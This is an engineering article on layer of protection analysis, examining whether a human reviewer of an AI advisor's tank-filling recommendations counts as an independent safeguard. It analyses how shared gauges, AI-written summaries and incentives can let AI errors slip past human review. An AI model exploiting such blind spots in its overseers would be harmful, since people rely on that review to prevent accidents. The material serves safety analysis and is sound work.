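# When human review of an AI recommendation counts as an independent protection layer

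## How layer of protection analysis decides which safeguards count

Engineers in the chemical and fuel industries use layer of protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a particular accident will happen and whether the safeguards against it are good enough. The analyst multiplies the frequency of the accident's cause by the chance that each safeguard fails, then compares the result with a frequency that the company or its regulator will tolerate. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently, so much of the analyst's work is deciding which safeguards to count. That decision is harder when the safeguard is a person, and harder still when the person's job is to check an AI system's recommendations.

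A chemical plant usually has many safeguards, such as control systems, alarms, relief valves, blast walls and people. Before layer of protection analysis (LOPA), engineers had no agreed way to decide how many were enough. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), the loudest or most persistent person in the room sometimes decided. Several companies developed the method separately during the 1990s, and at a 1997 conference in Atlanta their engineers agreed that it deserved a book. CCPS published that book, *Layer of Protection Analysis*, in 2001. Analysts mostly estimate to the nearest power of ten and lean towards pessimism, so a LOPA is quick but its answers are rough.

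LOPA spread in Britain because of an accident at the Buncefield depot in Hertfordshire. On 11 December 2005, a petrol tank there overflowed and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people, according to the regulators' account, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. Regulators and industry then settled on LOPA as the common way to decide how reliable the overfill protection on such tanks must be. *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), published by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national safety regulator, contains the resulting guidance.

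### The sum

A LOPA deals with one scenario at a time, pairing one cause with one harmful consequence. The cause, called the initiating event, might be a stuck gauge or someone opening the wrong valve. For equipment failures, the analyst looks up a failure rate per year. For human error, HSE multiplies the number of times people do the task each year by the probability of a mistake each time. A weekly task with an error probability of 0.01 gives 52 × 0.01, or 0.52 initiating events a year.

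Layer of protection analysis rates a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it fails when needed. The analyst may claim a risk reduction, called a credit, equal to 1 divided by the PFD, so a PFD of 0.1 gives a credit of ten. Only an independent protection layer (IPL) qualifies for credit. *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*, an entry in AIChE's safety glossary, defines an IPL as a device, system or action that can stop the scenario without being impaired by the initiating event or by the action of any other layer.

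Some factors that lower the risk are not safeguards at all. Spilt petrol may never ignite, and there may be nobody nearby if it does. Analysts call such probabilities conditional modifiers. As AIChE explains, they belong in the sum only when the target counts harm, such as deaths, and not when it counts leaks. With these pieces the calculation reads:

Accident frequency = initiating-event frequency × PFD of each layer × each conditional modifier

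When several causes can lead to the same accident, the analyst repeats the multiplication for each cause and adds the results. The formula in the HSE guidance also has a term for enabling conditions. For example, a tank can overflow only while somebody is filling it, so a gauge that fails at another time may do no harm.

The analyst then compares the total with a target. For a single scenario that could kill between two and ten people, HSE treats a frequency below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. If the frequency is between that and one in ten thousand a year, the site has to show that it has cut the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

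*Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* (Rajeshkumar M., 2026) gives an example in which an operator closes the wrong valve and cuts off the feed to a tank while a pump keeps emptying it. If the level falls too far, the pump's seal can fail and leak onto people nearby. The mistake happens about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. A low-level alarm should prompt someone to correct the mistake, and that response has a PFD of 0.1, so the frequency drops to 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year. The target is 0.001 a year, so the plant needs a further tenfold reduction, which an automatic trip that stops the pump provides if its PFD is 0.1. Such a trip is a safety instrumented function (SIF), an automatic or alarm-based protective function that engineers build and verify to a functional safety standard. If the target counted injuries, and someone was near the pump a fifth of the time,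 the analyst could also multiply the frequency by a conditional modifier of 0.2.

The arithmetic is simple, but it is easy to include a safeguard that should not count. The same example includes one, as shown later.

### Four tests for a safeguard

IEC 61511, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, is the standard for these protective functions in the process industries. Part 3 contains four tests for a protection layer. *A Discussion of Some Common Pitfalls* (Chambers and Pearson, 2011) quotes them from the first edition and reviews the mistakes that regulators found in the LOPA studies of British fuel depots after Buncefield. Part 3 is guidance, and the second edition, *Functional safety* (IEC, 2016), also keeps LOPA in an annex marked "informative".

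A layer passes the test of specificity if it is "designed to prevent or mitigate the consequences of one potentially hazardous event". That event may have several causes, and one layer may deal with all of them. A household smoke alarm fails this test against carbon monoxide, however well it works. The retaining wall around a fuel tank also fails if the scenario is an explosion, because the wall holds spilt liquid but, as HSE points out, does not prevent a vapour cloud.

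To count a layer as independent, the analyst must show that it has "no potential for common cause or common mode failure" with any other layer in the calculation. A common-cause failure is a single fault that defeats two layers. For example, if an electric cellar pump and a flood alarm are on the same circuit, a power cut disables both. The Buncefield tank had three alarms for three successive levels, but all three took their reading from one gauge, so none of them could sound when it stuck.

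A layer meets the dependability test if people can count on it to do its job, which means its designers have dealt with both random and systematic failures. A part wearing out is a random failure. A systematic failure is a mistake in design, installation or use, and it will recur until somebody corrects it. At Buncefield, a separate high-level switch should have shut off the flow after the gauge failed, but the switch needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, the contractor's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, so the switch failed to work when the petrol reached it.

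Auditability means that the layer's design allows "regular validation of the protective functions", so that someone can test the layer and keep the results. A depot worker who glances at the tanks when passing may be very reliable, but the site has no way of knowing, and HSE gives no credit for occasional checks of this kind. *Auditing IPLs Using Safety Critical Functions Manuals* (2014) observes that teams typically do not address auditability during the LOPA, and often leave it until someone has to carry out the audit.

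Other guidance divides the criteria differently. HSE requires a layer to be effective, independent and auditable. CCPS now lists seven attributes: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. The last two concern who can alter a layer and how the company reviews an alteration before making it. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a note from a safety consultancy, treats integrity and dependability as the same attribute and specificity as optional. Each of these lists applies to a safeguard in a particular scenario. As Primatech notes, the same safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another.

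### Why independence carries the arithmetic

Suppose a scenario has two layers, A and B, each with a PFD of 0.1. The chance that both fail on the same demand is:

P(A and B both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

If the two failures are unrelated, the probability that B fails when A has failed stays at 0.1, and the probability that both fail is 0.01, a credit of 100. If whatever disables A always disables B, the first probability is 1 and the second is 0.1. Layer B then adds no protection, even though the worksheet still lists it separately.

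Even partial sharing of failures can substantially raise the chance that both layers fail together. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from a shared fault, that fault alone defeats both layers on 0.01 of demands, which equals the total expected if the layers were fully independent. Unrelated failures that happen to coincide add about 0.008, for a total near 0.018. If half of each layer's failures are shared, the total is about 0.053, and the pair should receive a credit of 19 instead of 100. Testing A or B alone would still give a PFD of 0.1, so the error shows up only when the two are assessed together.

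At Buncefield, an analyst who gave each of the three gauge alarms a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 would have calculated a combined PFD of 0.001. But all three relied on the same gauge, so once it stuck, their combined PFD was 1. The separate switch appeared much more independent because it did not use the gauge. However, the COMAH Competent Authority traced the failures of both systems to poor management of the site and its equipment, so a shared cause can be organisational as well as physical.

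Human errors can also have a common cause. Chambers and Pearson describe a study in which one operator read a tank's level from the gauge and a second confirmed it by dipping the tank. The site claimed an error probability of 0.001 for each operator and multiplied the two to get one error in a million. Chambers and Pearson rejected the result because two operators who work together at one site are likely to depend on each other. HSE's rules on cross-checks are based on the same concern. Chambers and Pearson also thought 0.001 was too optimistic for either operator alone.

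The pump example has a similar flaw. In Rajeshkumar M.'s account, an operator closes the wrong valve, and the alarm layer fails if "the operator", apparently the same person, ignores the alarm. Under the article's own conditions, a human response counts only if the person responding is not the one who caused the trouble. As the simplest approach, HSE recommends assuming that someone who has just made the initiating error will not respond correctly to the alarm that follows. Without the alarm layer, the calculated frequency is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01 a year, which is ten times the target. The automatic trip would need a PFD of 0.01 to meet the target.

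The operator can still count as a layer in other scenarios. If a gauge fails while an operator is filling a tank, HSE accepts that the same operator may count as a layer by responding to a separate alarm, because the operator has made no error in that scenario. The test is whether the layer includes whatever has already failed.

How strict the test should be is less settled than the wording quoted earlier suggests. If "no potential" for common-cause failure were taken literally, almost no two safeguards on the same site could both count. Part 1 of IEC 61511, which contains the standard's requirements, is less strict. In the passage HSE quotes, it requires the likelihood of such failures to be "sufficiently low" compared with the reliability the layers need to achieve. HSE accordingly allows two versions of the method. In the simple one, a single shared sensor, valve or person means the second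 layer doesn't count. The detailed one leaves room for awkward cases by letting the analyst claim some credit despite a shared part, but the analyst has to examine how each part can fail and justify the amount claimed.

### How a person becomes a layer

A person can have several roles in a LOPA. If a person's mistake starts the scenario, the mistake is the initiating event. Rajeshkumar M. explains that someone who presses a shutdown button as a planned step in a safety instrumented function (SIF) is part of that function, along with the button and its wiring. When a person counts as a separate protection layer, it is normally because they respond to an alarm.

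HSE breaks an alarm layer into four elements: a sensor, a device that displays or sounds the alarm, an operator, and a final element, such as a valve, that stops the process. In a simple LOPA, all four must be separate from the initiating event and from every other layer. An alarm from a stuck gauge is therefore worthless if that gauge started the scenario, and the operator needs another way to stop the flow if the scenario began with a valve that would not close. The operator also has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong, choose a response and carry it out in time, which requires written instructions and regular practice. Chambers and Pearson found that many studies described only the level detector and the alarm, not who would respond or how the flow of fuel would be stopped. Even a complete alarm layer usually gets a PFD no lower than 0.1, the limit for alarms outside the functional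 safety standard.

The separate sensor is important here. Until the alarm sounds, the operator may be satisfied with the filling operation, perhaps because a faulty gauge shows a normal level. The alarm gives the operator a reason to check again, based on a different measurement of the same tank.

Companies can also place a human reviewer after an AI advisor, an AI system that recommends actions. The reviewer must accept, change or reject each recommendation before it takes effect. Unlike the operator in an alarm layer, the reviewer has no separate alarm to identify a recommendation that needs stopping. The reviewer sees the recommendation first and starts any checking from it, even though it may be wrong.

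Can an analyst still count that review as an independent protection layer, and if so, how much credit does it deserve?

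## Describing the scenario: the AI error, the demand and the reviewer's place

Before crediting a review, the analyst has to write down which AI error the reviewer must stop. "The AI gets it wrong" is too vague, because a reviewer who reliably catches one kind of error may be unable to catch another. For a check by one worker that another has opened a valve, HSE tells analysts to treat a valve left shut, the wrong valve opened and the right valve only partly opened as separate errors. For each error, the analyst must explain why the checker would notice what the first worker missed.

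An AI error also needs to be described specifically. "The AI recommends more petrol than the tank has room for, the operator pumps it and the tank overflows" is specific enough to analyse. If the AI recommends the wrong tank, a tank may also overflow, but the reviewer would need different information to catch the mistake, so it is a separate scenario.

Most industrial AI still only advises, according to *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026), an essay by a consultant with more than 45 years in process automation. The software looks for patterns in plant data, warns of developing problems and recommends actions, but a person makes the final decision. One example is Experion Operations Assistant, which TotalEnergies has been piloting at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas. Its maker, Honeywell (2025), reported that the software forecast five events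 on one refinery unit, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, which gave the operators time to correct the problem. These are a vendor's preliminary figures, and Honeywell did not report how many events the software missed or how often it gave a false warning, both of which an analyst would need to know.

### The tank-filling example

This case and its numbers are hypothetical. A fuel depot uses an AI advisor to recommend how much petrol to pump into a tank for each of 200 transfers a year. An operator reviews each quantity before pumping starts. One recommendation in 200 is so high that pumping the full amount would overflow the tank. This error is the initiating event, and it happens once a year (200 × 1/200).

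If the reviewer misses the error, an automatic trip should close the inlet valve when the level gets too high. The trip has a PFD of 0.01. If it fails too, the probability that the vapour ignites with people present is 0.1. The target frequency for this accident is 0.0001 a year.

No credit for the reviewer: 1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 a year

Tenfold credit for the reviewer: 1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year

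With a tenfold credit the depot just meets its target, and with no credit it misses the target by a factor of ten.

The number of transfers is realistic. *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* (Chambers, Wilday and Turner, 2009) examined studies that British fuel sites sent to HSE. One site made 192 transfers a year and estimated that its staff miscalculated the ullage, the free space left in a tank, in 4.8% of them, or 9.22 times a year. Chambers and colleagues thought the error rate reasonable. The AI in the example makes dangerous errors about a tenth as often, though the comparison is rough because not every miscalculated ullage would lead to an overflow.

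The depot's reviewer sees 200 recommendations a year, but only one is a demand, a case in which the review has to catch an error. The PFD describes performance on that one case. A reviewer who accepted every recommendation would make the right decision 99.5% of the time and have a PFD of 1.

### When there is no recommendation to review

An AI advisor makes an error of commission when it recommends something wrong, such as a quantity that is too high. It can also make an error of omission by failing to recommend something the situation requires. Suppose the depot also relies on the AI to recommend an early stop if a second pipeline unexpectedly starts feeding the same tank. If this happens after the operator has approved a correct quantity, and the AI misses the extra flow, the operator receives no recommendation to review.

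Checks between people have the same weakness. HSE notes that a procedure may call for the checker only after the first worker finishes the task. If the first worker forgets the task, nobody asks for the check, so the analyst should not claim credit for it. By the same reasoning, a review that starts only when a recommendation arrives has a PFD of 1 for cases where the AI fails to make one.

Omissions can matter even when they are rare. If the depot's AI failed to recommend a necessary stop once in ten years, the extra accident frequency would be 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.0001 a year. Wrong quantities contribute the same amount when the reviewer is credited with a tenfold reduction, even though they happen ten times as often. Together, the two errors would put the depot at twice its target. The main example leaves omissions out, but a real study would need a separate scenario for them.

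Sites can make some omissions visible. If the pump cannot start until somebody enters a quantity, a missing quantity will delay the transfer and someone will ask why. An operator could also check the tank level every half hour, regardless of what the AI has recommended. This check might earn credit, but the analyst would have to assess it separately because it is a different task from reviewing recommendations.

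If a forecasting tool like the one at Port Arthur misses an event, operators should be no worse off than they were without it, provided they still watch for the ordinary alarm. In its guidance on software that helps with tank filling, HSE warns analysts to look for operators who have come to rely on the software to tell them when to act.

### Four ways to combine a person and an AI

The analyst also needs to establish who makes the decision and who checks it. The table compares four arrangements. A candidate layer is one the analyst might credit, but only if it passes the four tests for a protection layer.

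| Arrangement | What starts the scenario | Candidate layer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recommends and a person approves | A wrong recommendation | The person's review |
| The person decides and the AI checks | The person's wrong decision | The AI check, if it can block the action or alert somebody else |
| The AI selects which cases a person sees | A wrong recommendation | The selection and the review, counted together |
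| The AI acts and a person may intervene | A wrong action by the AI | The person's intervention, if something separate from the AI prompts it |

The depot uses approval, the arrangement in which Koelemij calls the human "the final barrier between the recommendation and the consequence". This fairly describes who has the last word on a recommendation, but an analyst can't tell from it how often the person will stop a bad one. At the depot, the trip comes after the reviewer, so the reviewer is not the last safeguard.

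If the operator calculates the quantity and the AI checks it, the operator's mistake becomes the initiating event. Under HSE's simplest rule, a warning sent to the same operator gets no credit as a protection layer, as with the alarm in the pump example. HSE takes a similar view of existing software aids, such as alarms that operators set to tell them a transfer is nearly finished. These aids depend on the operator who has to stop the transfer, so they count towards that operator's reliability and not as a layer.

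An AI check that prevents the pump from starting has a stronger claim to be an independent protection layer, because it works without the operator's cooperation. But HSE allows a risk reduction credit of no more than ten for instrumented protection that does not meet the functional safety standard. Koelemij doubts that AI belongs in a protective role at all and considers "probabilistic, adaptive, or opaque" behaviour extremely difficult to justify there.

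When the AI selects the cases for review, the reviewer can only catch errors in those it sends. Suppose the AI sends 60% of the dangerous recommendations to the reviewer, who stops 90% of those. The review then stops 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of all dangerous recommendations, so the PFD is 0.46 and the credit is about two. Testing the reviewer only on the selected cases would give a PFD of 0.1 and suggest a credit of ten. Even a perfect reviewer could not bring the PFD below 0.4, the share of dangerous cases that the AI never sends. The selection is therefore part of the layer, and the analyst has to measure how many dangerous cases it leaves out.

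In the last arrangement, the AI starts the pump and sets the quantity itself, but an operator can stop it. Rajeshkumar M. distinguishes this sort of intervention from a planned action because it comes after somebody has detected a deviation, when time is usually short. It may count as a layer if it is independent and prevents the situation from escalating. Besides a stop button, the operator needs a way to find out that the AI has made a mistake. With a separate high-level alarm, the arrangement becomes much like an ordinary alarm layer.

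### Counting each check once

HSE lists double counting of human tasks among the common failings in early LOPA studies of tank overfill. One of the studies that Chambers and colleagues reviewed, from a site they call Company A, is an example. For ships delivering too much kerosene, the company multiplied 25 deliveries a year by three probabilities: 0.001 that the ship carried more than its documents showed, 0.001 that an outside inspector missed the excess, and 0.1 that the tank operator failed to notice during the transfer. This gave 2.5 initiating events per million years. The study then counted the operators again by listing their monitoring of the level gauges as a protection layer.

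Chambers and colleagues judged the company's initiating event frequencies too low. They suspected that it had counted the same monitoring twice, once in the frequency of the initiating event and once as a protection layer. If so, removing the monitoring from the initiating event would raise its estimated frequency tenfold. The company could still have claimed the monitoring, but only as a protection layer.

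For the depot, too, an analyst can either count the review as a layer with a PFD of 0.1 or start the calculation from the frequency at which dangerous quantities get past the review, 0.1 times a year. Either method gives an accident frequency of 0.0001 a year. Using both counts the review twice and gives 0.00001, which makes the depot look ten times safer than it is.

#### The person who caused the error

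A person who causes an error cannot also earn credit for catching it. Suppose the depot's operator enters the wrong current tank level into the AI system, which then recommends a dangerously high quantity. Because the operator's mistake started the scenario, the operator's review gets no credit under HSE's simplest rule. If the AI instead miscalculated from correct data, the operator has made no error yet, and the review could still count as an independent protection layer.

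The analyst should therefore divide the dangerous recommendations by cause. If operators' typing mistakes led to 30% of them, the review would get no credit for those 0.3 demands a year. With a PFD of 0.1 on the other 0.7, the reviewer would miss 0.07, so 0.37 a year would reach the trip. Overall, the review would reduce demands on the trip by a factor of 2.7 instead of ten.

Equipment that contributed to the cause is also excluded. In an example from Process Improvement Institute (2026), a process safety consultancy, an operator relying on a level reading fails to switch in time from a storage sphere that is running low. The level indication and its alarm get no credit because they are "part of the cause". An alarm from a separate safety transmitter could count as a layer, with the operator having more than an hour to respond. Under HSE's simplest rule, however, someone other than the operator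 who failed to switch would have to respond.

Review by a colleague may not be independent either. In *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA*, Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026) rule out using any work group, such as an operations shift, more than once in the same scenario. Bridges and Dowell led the writing of the first LOPA textbook. The three also say that if layers are not independent, the analyst must replace LOPA with event trees or fault trees, which are diagrams that trace how combinations of failures lead to an accident.

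HSE is more flexible. It allows credit when one person sends fuel to the wrong tank and a sufficiently independent person controls the filling. It also allows a human reliability specialist to estimate how often people recover from their own errors. For a quick LOPA, the work-group rule is safer because the analyst does not have to judge how independent two people on the same shift are.

#### Errors already included in the rate

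HSE treats an operator's checks of their own work as part of that operator's basic error rate, unless a separate assessment of error recovery supports a further claim. The same should apply to an AI advisor that recalculates its answer before displaying it. If the depot measured the error rate of 1 in 200 from the displayed quantities, that rate already includes the effect of the recalculation, so the analyst cannot count the recalculation as another layer.

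A similar mistake is to count errors per task and then also reduce the frequency because the tank is filling for only part of the year, which HSE says an analyst should not do. The AI can recommend a dangerous quantity only when there is a transfer, so the count of 200 transfers already accounts for the time when the tank is not filling.

A harder problem arises if the supplier measured the AI's accuracy while people were reviewing its recommendations. Chambers and colleagues raised a similar question about a study of Company A's tank gauges, which multiplied a gauge failure rate of 0.1 a year by a 0.1 probability that the operator would not notice the failure. They could not tell whether the failure rate already took the operator into account.

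Suppose the depot's supplier had counted dangerous quantities only in completed transfers, after reviewers had corrected what they could. If those reviewers had a PFD of 0.1, a final rate of 1 in 200 would mean that 1 in 20 of the AI's original recommendations was dangerous. The depot would then face ten demands a year instead of one. Its own reviewer, with the same PFD, would let through one a year, and the accident frequency would be 1 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.001 a year. An analyst who took the supplier's figure as the AI's own error rate and credited the reviewer again would calculate 0.0001 and wrongly conclude that the depot met its target.

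To avoid this, the depot needs a record of what the AI recommended before anyone changed it. Staff can then compare each original quantity with the space actually available in the tank.

### Testing a model that multiplies human and AI layers

In *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, Wen (2023) proposed modelling human-AI collaboration as a series of protection layers. Wen used "AI" to mean conventional plant automation, including the ordinary control system and automatic safety systems, and left machine-learning controllers for later work. The case study concerns a vessel that separates gas from liquid and could explode if the pressure rises too high.

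The model assumes that some deviation in the control system is always present, so the calculation starts from a probability of 1. It then multiplies the failure probabilities of the control system (0.01), an operator responding to an alarm (0.1), the automatic safety system (0.01) and a manual shutdown (0.01):

1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

People perform two of these four layers, and Wen does not require those people to come from different work groups. If the same shift performs both layers, the rule that Bridges and colleagues give allows only one to be counted. Counting the alarm response but not the manual shutdown raises the result a hundredfold, to 0.00001.

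The model also credits the control system with stopping a deviation that began in that same system, which is doubtful. The 0.01 could be read as the probability that control fails, in which case that failure would be the cause of the scenario and the arithmetic would not change. But if the deviation is a control failure, HSE's simple method gives the control system no credit. Removing that 0.01 as well raises the result to 0.001, ten thousand times the original figure.

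Wen also analysed the vessel with a Bayesian network, a model that can represent how one failure changes the probability of another. It gave accident probabilities from 0.00000762 to 0.00011, about 76 to 1,100 times the simple product. Correcting only the double-counted people gives 0.00001, within that range. However, the network used different failure data, some of it based on expert judgement. The agreement may therefore be partly coincidence, and dependence between layers cannot explain the whole difference between the network's results and the simple product.

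The depot could not use the model's figure of 0.1 for its reviewer either. Wen took that figure from typical values for an operator responding to an alarm, but the depot's reviewer has to find the one dangerous quantity among 200 without an alarm.

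## Tracing what the reviewer and the AI share

The closest precedent in process safety for reviewing an AI's recommendation is one worker checking another's task. HSE gives rules for these cross-checks in Annex 6 of its LOPA guidance. The Process Safety Leadership Group, a body of regulators, companies and trade unions, wrote the guidance after Buncefield. The annex begins with a warning that checking often reduces risk less than people expect. Operators may be reluctant to check a colleague's work, or may assume that someone experienced has done the task correctly.

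The annex centers on the earlier question of why a checker would spot an error that the first worker missed. At the depot, the analyst has to explain in writing how the reviewer would notice a dangerous quantity that the AI advisor missed.

Suppose a tank holds 1,000 cubic metres and already contains 700, but its gauge is stuck at 400. The AI calculates that 600 are free and recommends pumping in 500. A reviewer reads the same gauge, subtracts 400 from 1,000, also gets 600 and approves. The reviewer has followed the procedure correctly, but only the trip can now prevent an overflow. If the gauge had been right and the AI had subtracted wrongly, the same check would have caught the error.

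A reviewer can be independent of the AI for one kind of error and completely dependent on it for another. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) makes a similar point about AI models that write software and the models or people who test it. Independence is a relation between the checker and the AI whose work is checked, so nobody can establish it by examining the checker alone.

### Three ways to get a valve wrong

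HSE applies this question to the three valve errors mentioned earlier. If the worker forgets to open the valve, the check may never happen, just as a reviewer has nothing to check when the AI makes no recommendation. The other two errors reach the checker.

When the worker opens the wrong valve, the analyst has to find out how the checker knows which valve to look at. If the worker points it out, the checker can confirm that it is open but not that it is the right one, so the check gets no credit. The same is true if both people took the valve number from the same faulty document. The AI equivalent is a recommendation for the wrong tank. If the delivery is meant for tank 9 but the AI names tank 7 and displays tank 7's level beside the quantity, the reviewer can confirm only that the petrol would fit in tank 7. To catch the error, the reviewer needs to get the delivery order from somewhere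 other than the AI's display.

A worker may also open the right valve only part of the way. The worker and the checker then look at the same valve, and HSE considers credit hard to justify unless the checker can see something the worker could not. Similarly, a recommendation can specify the right tank and product but too large a quantity. Five hundred cubic metres may be an ordinary delivery, so the number would not look suspicious. The reviewer needs other evidence, such as a dip (a manual measurement of the depth of liquid in the tank).

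### What a check needs before it earns credit

HSE allows credit only for cross-checks that are independent, effective, recorded and formally required by the operating procedure. Habitual checks do not qualify, partly because they can change over time without review. The written procedure alone gets no credit, because a document cannot detect a hazard or close a valve.

The analyst also has to visit the site to find out what people actually do. A procedure may require a checker to look at a valve, when in practice the checker asks the worker whether it is shut. Similarly, the depot's procedure might require the reviewer to compare the quantity with the tank level, while the reviewer actually reads the level from the AI's explanation.

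An effective check includes a response. Chambers (2016), in *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis*, observes that sites often claim credit for detecting a hazard without considering what the operator does next. A reviewer who doubts a quantity but can only add a comment to the log has not stopped the transfer. If the log contains only the word "approved", an auditor cannot tell whether the reviewer compared the quantity with anything.

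HSE uses four levels of dependency to assess independence. The right-hand column below illustrates them with the stuck gauge, though a specialist might place some of the examples differently.

| Dependency | HSE's description, in brief | A review at the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | There is no good reason why the checker should find the error | The reviewer reads the same gauge |
| High | The checker can work out the right action alone, but has a common link with the first person or is likely to repeat the error | A colleague who knows the gauge reading dips the tank to confirm it |
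| Moderate | The link is weak, or there is a moderate chance of the same error | A colleague dips the tank without knowing the gauge reading, but the reviewer has already seen the AI's quantity |
| Low | The checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to reveal errors | The reviewer calculates the free space from that dip before seeing the AI's quantity |

The scale has no level for complete independence. It also has no numbers, because HSE wants a specialist to determine and justify the error probability in each case. Possible values come later, when the credit is set.

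HSE allows no credit if the analyst is in doubt or cannot justify a claim. This rule is deliberately harsh, since a doubtful check may still catch some errors. The depot therefore gives the reviewer no credit at first, which leaves the accident frequency above the target. The depot then has to show why the reviewer would catch what the AI missed.

Checking can also make the original work worse. HSE warns that workers may take less care when they know someone will check their work. The people responsible for an AI advisor can also become less careful, though the AI itself does not. A manager might accept a less accurate model, or postpone repairing a gauge, because "the operator looks at everything anyway". Dangerous recommendations would then become more frequent, and the analyst would need to raise the initiating-event frequency.

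French guidance is less strict about people checking their own work. Under *Approach for evaluating human safety barriers* (2009), from INERIS, an institute that studies industrial risks, a check can be independent if a different person does it or if the same person does it in a separate work sequence. In one example, an operator cleans a reactor, closes the valve at the bottom, and checks the valve before the next filling. The check counts if the operator has done another job since the cleaning, such as checking the raw materials, but not if it directly follows the cleaning.

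By that standard, an operator who typed the wrong tank level into the AI system might earn credit for reviewing the AI's quantity later in the shift, although HSE's simplest rule would allow none. The delay would help only if the operator checked the tank again, because the AI's quantity would agree with the level typed earlier. INERIS would also exclude a check against the typed level, because it requires both the operator and the equipment they use to be independent of whatever caused the scenario.

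### Why one in a million was wrong

The site that multiplied two error rates of 0.001 to claim one error in a million had a better case than many, because its second operator confirmed the first operator's gauge reading with a dip, which a stuck gauge would not have affected. The first operator then used the confirmed level to calculate the free space and set the quantity at which to stop the transfer.

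The main objection was that the two operators were likely to depend on each other. The human factors specialists whom Chambers and Pearson cite expect the same of an operator and a supervisor. For example, someone who knows the gauge reading and expects to confirm it might misread an awkward dip as matching it, or skip the dip and report agreement. If the second operator did this in one in ten of the cases where the first had gone wrong, the chance of both failing would be 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.0001, a hundred times the site's figure. In some cases a second check may add nothing, which would leave the probability at 0.001.

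The other objection was to the 0.001 figure itself. The site had taken it from a table in an informative annex of IEC 61511, and Chambers and Pearson describe the data there as generic and of unknown origin. The regulator's specialists would want strong evidence for such a low rate, including a task analysis, training, regular audits and records of past performance.

The check also covered less than the multiplication implied. It covered the level, but the first operator alone then calculated the free space by subtraction, so even a perfect dip would not have caught a mistake in that calculation.

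An analyst could repeat the site's error with an AI advisor by using the reviewer's error rate for routine tasks when the calculation needs the reviewer's PFD. The depot's AI makes a dangerous recommendation once in 200 transfers. If the reviewer makes a mistake in one in 1,000 routine tasks, the analyst would multiply the two rates and get one dangerous approval in 200,000 transfers.

INERIS accounts for trust between colleagues by limiting how much credit a second check can add. In its example, a production operator and then the company's laboratory measure the acidity of the same mixture before a reaction starts. The second check can improve the combined credit by at most about a factor of ten, even if it would have earned more alone. INERIS sets this limit because colleagues who trust each other may come to informal arrangements. The limit is a cautious rule of thumb, not a measurement,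 but it avoids the worst of the multiplication error.

### How to list the shared elements

The analyst starts with one dangerous error and traces each piece of information the AI used back to the instrument, document or person that supplied it. The analyst then does the same for everything the reviewer looks at, preferably while watching some real reviews. Wherever the two paths meet, the analyst asks what would happen if the information there were wrong. Finally, the analyst traces how the reviewer's rejection would reach the pump, because a reviewer may recognise an error and still be unable to stop it.

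The table lists the elements to look for. Tests that use false data belong in a simulator or on a system that cannot start the pump.

| Shared element | Fault that affects both | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor or record | A stuck gauge or wrong entry gives both the same false level | Compare readings with dips, then supply a false level and see whether the reviewer objects |
| AI-written summary | The AI's mistake reappears in the summary, or the summary omits the fact that would reveal it | Give some reviewers the summary and others the original records |
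| Screen | Both use the same old value, or the reviewer's view of the correct one is hidden | Change a value at its source and see whether, and where, the change appears |
| Reference documents | Both calculate from the same wrong tank capacity | Check the document against the tank, not against a copy |
| Training and guidelines | Both apply a rule that does not fit the case | Use cases in which the usual rule gives the wrong answer |
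| Manager and incentives | The same pressure reduces the AI's safety margin and discourages the reviewer from refusing | Find out who sets the margin and who answers for delays, and compare refusals on busy and quiet days |
| Means of action | A fault in the control software produces the bad command and also blocks the refusal | Reject a test recommendation and confirm that the pump stays off |

A shared sensor is usually the easiest common element to find, and someone from outside the site may be able to expose its faults. In the tank-filling example in Chambers (2020), *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*, a representative of the fuel's owner or the shipping company may dip the tank before and after filling and compare the results with the gauge. HSE lists third-party dips among the checks that may reduce risk.

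An AI-written summary can bring back a dependence that the site thought it had removed. The depot might arrange for an independent dip, but the AI might summarise it as "level confirmed" without mentioning that it predates the previous delivery. Buying the summarising software from another supplier may not help much. Ghanem notes that suppliers often train their models on overlapping public data, so a different supplier is weak evidence of different errors.

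Shared documents and guidelines are harder to test because the AI and the reviewer can both follow them correctly and still be wrong. If an engineer enters a tank's capacity as 1,200 cubic metres instead of 1,000, both will overestimate the free space by 200 cubic metres. Ghanem describes the same problem in software, where checking a program against its specification doesn't reveal errors in the specification itself. His remedy is a review by whoever owns the underlying requirement. At the depot, that would be someone who can compare the capacity table with the actual tank. The AI and the reviewer can also find the same case difficult without sharing any document or sensor, which the next section covers.

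Buncefield had problems with several of the other elements. The control room had one screen for the gauging system, and staff could fully view only one tank at a time. On the night of the accident, according to the COMAH Competent Authority, the window for the overflowing tank was at or near the back of a stack of four others. The screen also had a red "stop" button that should have closed the valves at the side of the tank, but nobody had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know this, and the maintenance contractor had never tested the button.

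Staff were also under pressure to keep fuel moving. They understood that two of the three pipelines had priority, because the site might have to pay a penalty for slowing or stopping them. An AI advisor trained on records of transfers made under that pressure could learn to recommend the narrow margins that staff had come to accept. An operator from the same control room might see nothing unusual in those margins. A reviewer with a different manager would be less exposed to the penalty, but could still rely on the same gauge.

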